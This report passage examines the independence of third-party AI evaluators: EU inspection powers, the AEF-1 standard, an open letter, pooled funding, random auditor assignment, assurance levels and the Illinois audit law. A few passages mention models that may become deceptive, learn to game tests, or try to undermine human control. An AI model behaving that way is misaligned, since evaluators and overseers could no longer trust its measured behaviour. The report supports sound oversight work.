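A company that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. They must have up-to-date expertise and be independent of any AI provider. Accenture would presumably fail the independence requirement because of its business with Anthropic. METR has a better case, and it already advises the AI Office under contract, though its free tokens might raise questions about its independence. An outside evaluator appointed this way would have both public funding and legally enforceable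 access, which no evaluator described so far in this report has had at a laboratory.

The Commission has used its weaker powers first. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said AI providers should "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Nothing public suggests that the Commission has yet compelled a company to open a model for evaluation.

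The Act also covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so it's less clear how far the Commission could go with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic first offered only to American organisations. A company could delay a European release to avoid an evaluation, much as Reynolds fears companies would do in Britain. The Commission declined to say which versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were available in the EU, so outsiders can't easily check whether this is already happening.

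### Staff, computing and knowing what to request

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work, so 36 people with similar skills could do many investigations of that size. Finding and keeping such people is harder, because the laboratories are competing to hire them, but AISI has recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

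Testing also needs computing power, and AISI warned in July 2026 that the most informative tests may be expensive and that cheaper ones can understate a model's hacking ability (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A regulator with full legal access but a small computing budget could conclude in good faith that a model can't do something that a well-funded attacker would get it to do. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to first identify which results would change a decision, then begin with quick tests and state the limits of their work.

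The AI Office will also have to know which records to request. It could easily miss some, as the European Medicines Agency did with the Tamiflu reports. Laboratories' internal tests and monitoring systems change quickly, and outsiders rarely see a list of them. Before asking for access, the Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company to learn about its internal testing and safeguards. That should help, although the company will be describing its own records to a body that can fine it.

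Companies can also comply with a legal order to provide access to a model without being very helpful. AI Lab Watch quoted Anthropic as saying that its early work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end". AISI and METR have relied on that kind of help, and on staff willing to explain confusing results. A legal order probably can't secure the same effort from the engineers who know the model best.

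## Proposals for loosening each kind of dependence

The EU has given a regulator the power to demand access, but most evaluators still work on terms that an AI company sets. Those terms depend on who pays, chooses the evaluator, grants access and controls publication. Proposals for reform range from a checklist that evaluators fill in themselves to a state law, but most would take only one or two of these roles away from the company.

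### The AEF-1 checklist

The AI Evaluator Forum published its AEF-1 standard in December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist, which METR completed for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

Section 2.2 bars the company under test from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares, and to say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. A fee alone isn't control, so the company can presumably pay for an evaluation that meets the standard.

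Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment question covers only the present. It does not cover people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR evidently told readers more than the checklist required.

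Section 2.2 also mentions only the company under test, not its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar the work. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rival's stake would be more likely to make an evaluator too harsh than too lenient.

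Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator who goes easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. That is true, but no disclosure rule could, because every evaluator that needs a company's permission has this conflict and would disclose the same thing.

### The open letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter published on 18 September, six days after Altman promised employee-like access. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its conditions are stricter than AEF-1's, and four of them bear directly on dependence:

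| | What the letter requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Frontier companies don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant commercial business with it, and don't make payment depend on findings | Whether the company may pay an ordinary fee |
| **Access** | The same systems, data, tools and workspaces as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and candid one-to-one conversations with employees | Who decides which evaluators to admit |
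| **Retaliation** | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after unflattering conclusions | How to stop a company from ending access |
| **Redaction** | A time-limited process, only for critical interests in intellectual property, security, privacy, customers' information and public safety | Who decides whether a redaction qualifies |

The ban on other significant business would rule out Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator, because the two companies also sell Claude projects together. The letter doesn't define "significant", but their joint business group would surely qualify. Anthropic's test is instead whether the evaluator depends on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture could argue that it passes, since it would survive losing Anthropic's business. That argument wouldn't work under the letter's rule, which applies however little the evaluator needs the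 money.

The condition on retaliation is broad enough to cover a company that ends an evaluator's access out of spite. But the letter's specific protections are against lawsuits and lost funding, which matter less to an evaluator like METR than losing access.

The redaction rule might not have changed much in METR's November assessment either. Anthropic said it removed evidence that could help its rivals, and a company can plausibly claim a critical intellectual property interest in withholding such evidence. The rule would be much stronger if someone outside the company judged each redaction.

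The letter also calls for several evaluators with different expertise, and for companies to let them say where they disagree. Anthropic is already working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Having several evaluators makes it harder for one favorable report to settle a question, but it also lets the company drop the most critical evaluator more easily without appearing to end outside scrutiny.

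Nobody enforces these conditions. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, and two months later Transluce agreed to terms with OpenAI that fall short of it on both access and publication. The Forum's twelve members could bargain together, for example by refusing any contract without the redaction rule, but a laboratory might then turn to evaluators outside the Forum.

### Pooled funding

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies in 2025. If five companies contributed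 that much, the fund would receive $50 million to $250 million a year. For comparison, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

The fund would stop a laboratory from choosing its own evaluator or cutting off the evaluator's fees after a bad report, but it might not make the evaluator less dependent.

Suppose an evaluator earns 20 units of income from each of five laboratories, and a harsh report on one of them has a 30% chance of losing that client. The expected loss is 6 units. If a pool pays the full 100 units instead, a 6% chance of being dropped by the pool produces the same expected loss. Pooling therefore helps only if the people who run the pool are less than a fifth as likely as a single laboratory to drop the evaluator over a harsh report.

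The members of an industry-run pool might be harder to offend when a report is about one company, because its competitors have little reason to defend it. A finding that hurts all the members, such as evidence that a training method they all use makes models deceptive, would offend them more easily. The pool would therefore give evaluators the least protection for findings of that kind, which could be among the most important.

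Koivula and Tlaie anticipate part of this problem. They propose that an independent nonprofit administer the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund. They also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But the companies could still stop contributing, and their industry body would play a large part in setting up the fund. A legally required levy, or several years' contributions paid in advance, would make the fund safer.

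*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* recommends funding evaluators with a mix of money from companies, governments and donors, so that none relies on a single funder. Companies would have no seats on the evaluators' boards. This is simpler than a central fund and probably easier to start. However, each company would tell its evaluator which tests it wanted, so it would still control what was tested.

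Neither proposal gives evaluators a right of access. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have enough access, but a fund that depends on voluntary contributions has little power to require it.

### Random assignment among a few evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse to act as an intermediary between laboratories and auditors. It would accredit auditors, finance the system through industry fees and assign an auditor to each audit. The memo favours overseeing private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. The fees would be opt-in, so laboratories could presumably stay out.

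The clearinghouse could assign auditors at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The shortage of qualified evaluators makes this harder, but random assignment would remove the incentive to be lenient even in a small pool. With only three evaluators in the draw, each has a one in three chance of getting the next job, whatever it wrote in its last report.

The scheme fails if the laboratory can reject evaluators. If it may reject one on security grounds, it could always reject the strictest of the three, and the other two would learn not to become the strictest. One rejection would do much less damage in a pool of twenty. With a small pool, somebody other than the laboratory therefore has to do the security vetting before the draw. OpenAI currently approves Transluce's staff itself.

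The clearinghouse would also have fewer evaluators to choose from than the number of accredited firms suggests. It would have to exclude those with conflicts of interest, then match the rest to the subject, since a team that specialises in biological weapons may know little about monitoring AI agents. If five laboratories each needed teams of five people in three subjects at once, the scheme would require 75 specialists, about twice METR's staff, not counting anyone needed to check their work.

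A cheaper version would leave evaluators with their current laboratories and randomise only the back-checks. A laboratory could still choose a lenient evaluator, but the evaluator couldn't predict which of its lenient judgments a second team would examine. The second team would also need the laboratory's permission, unless a law or contract had already granted it.

### Levels of assurance

In January 2026 a large group led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, published *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work from its proposals. They want auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims, and also to judge their practices against outside standards. The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust:

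- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

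To reach the higher levels, auditors would need access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff. The paper proposes adjusting this access to the scope of the audit. It also proposes that conclusions lapse when the conditions they depend on change, because a laboratory can update a model days after an audit.

The paper is more cautious about payment. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, for standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for cooling-off periods when people move between laboratories and auditors. It says the field should "urgently" explore alternatives to payment by the audited company, but doesn't make them a condition of auditing. Readers can therefore learn from a high assurance level how much the auditor could see, but little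 about who paid for the audit.

The paper suggests using government purchasing and insurance to encourage companies to accept audits. For example, a laboratory might have to give an auditor access before it could win a defence contract. Refusing access would remain legal but become expensive, although the largest laboratories could perhaps afford to lose some contracts.

European rules may go further on access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, a draft from the European Commission would let the Commission's evaluators demand model weights, inspect the systems that run a model, and have every level of access that a company gives its employees. That would make the open letter's condition on access a legal power, but only for evaluators working for the Commission.

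### Illinois and the federal draft

Of the three US states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but do not require them to use any (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

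Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an annual audit beginning in 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer hires the auditor, who must have technical expertise in AI safety. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses its internal compliance controls.

The developer pays the auditor, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the Illinois bill became law, the auditor can have no other financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The rule against other financial interests would probably exclude Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The auditor must also get access to what it reasonably needs.

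The Illinois law would put AI auditors in much the same position as company auditors. A developer couldn't lawfully deny its auditor access, but it could choose a more agreeable one the following year. The law would therefore remove much of the access dependence but leave the kind of financial dependence seen at Enron and in Gujarat. METR, which has the opposite arrangement, would have to take a laboratory's fee or find someone else to cover the cost if it became an Illinois auditor.

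The audit also tests only whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, not whether the model is safe. The central duty, according to LegiScan's summary of *IL SB0315* (2026), is to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Since the developer writes the framework, it could pass the audit by following a weak one.

Employees may be able to help the auditor learn what to ask for. The Act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with quarterly summaries for officers and directors. An auditor who read those summaries could learn of problems that no document request would have covered, although the reports go first to the company's leaders.

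The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress as of early December, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The government would choose them and presumably pay them, so companies would lose control over the evaluators' funding, selection and access. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which should give them a stronger reason to want faults found. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would still depend on politicians for their budgets and instructions, as AISI and CAISI do.

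### Trade secrets and scarce experts

Laboratories have good reasons to limit how many outsiders see their weights and training methods, but *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict contracts. It suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having AI summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. AI summaries would bring back the problem of evaluators relying on tools with the same blind spots as the system they are checking, particularly if the laboratory's own model wrote them.

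Cryptography may solve part of the problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that tests proprietary models in cryptographically secure environments. If this works well, an evaluator could keep its questions private while the company kept its model private. The method would suit benchmarks much better than investigations that involve reading documents and interviewing staff. It also wouldn't help decide what to publish when the finding itself would help a competitor.

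The shortage of experts is harder to fix. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) warns that the ability to check AI systems isn't growing as fast as their capabilities. Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools. These would free evaluators from some routine work, but tools can't yet replace the judgment needed for work such as METR's review of a company's safety argument.

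Strict conflict rules would make the shortage worse. *PNAS* requires disclosure of ties from the past four years, and a rule that barred people with such ties would exclude many of those who know laboratories best. Bak-Coleman cites a useful compromise that American heart associations apply to their medical guidelines. A panel member with a relevant tie, including one to a competitor's product, can join the discussion but can't vote on recommendations that the tie affects. An evaluator could let someone who recently worked at OpenAI explain how OpenAI's systems work, and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

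### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. An evaluator could have a company laptop and every password it asked for and still learn little. Suppose a laboratory says it monitored all its training runs and shows the evaluator logs from 40 monitored runs. The logs support the claim only if the evaluator can establish that there were 40 runs in total. To do so, the evaluator might compare the logs with computing bills, which the safety team doesn't control.

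Evaluators also lack settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI would try to undermine human control, as Cotra points out. A good score may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that kind of test. Gasser et al. (2026) argue more broadly in *AI's Measurement Trap* that the tools for measuring AI come from the same institutions as the models and respond to the same competitive pressures. As developers and models learn what evaluators look for, test results can become a worse guide to how the models behave in use.

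Independent funding would not fix a bad test, and neither would a legal right to run it on every model. This is a reason to pay evaluators to develop better methods as well as to deliver verdicts, and to require them to state what evidence would have changed their minds. Cutting their access would not help, because they need training records to find out whether a model learned to game a test, and they can hardly develop better methods without studying the most advanced systems.

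### When a weak audit is worse than none

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. A developer in Illinois could advertise a clean audit as proof that its models are safe, even if the auditor had confirmed only that the developer followed its own framework. Customers might be falsely reassured, as Enron's investors were by four years of clean audit opinions, and take fewer precautions than they would have without an audit.

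Supporters of audits take the danger seriously. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise" and proposes an American body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The AI Evaluator Forum says embedded evaluations should supplement, not replace, broader public transparency and outside research.

Assurance levels could also help if companies had to state the level wherever they cited an audit. A customer who saw "AAL-1" could look up the scale and learn that the auditor had relied heavily on the company's word. Most customers won't do that, so a plain sentence in the auditor's opinion would probably work better. An Illinois auditor could write that it had checked whether the developer complied with its own framework but had not assessed whether the framework was adequate.
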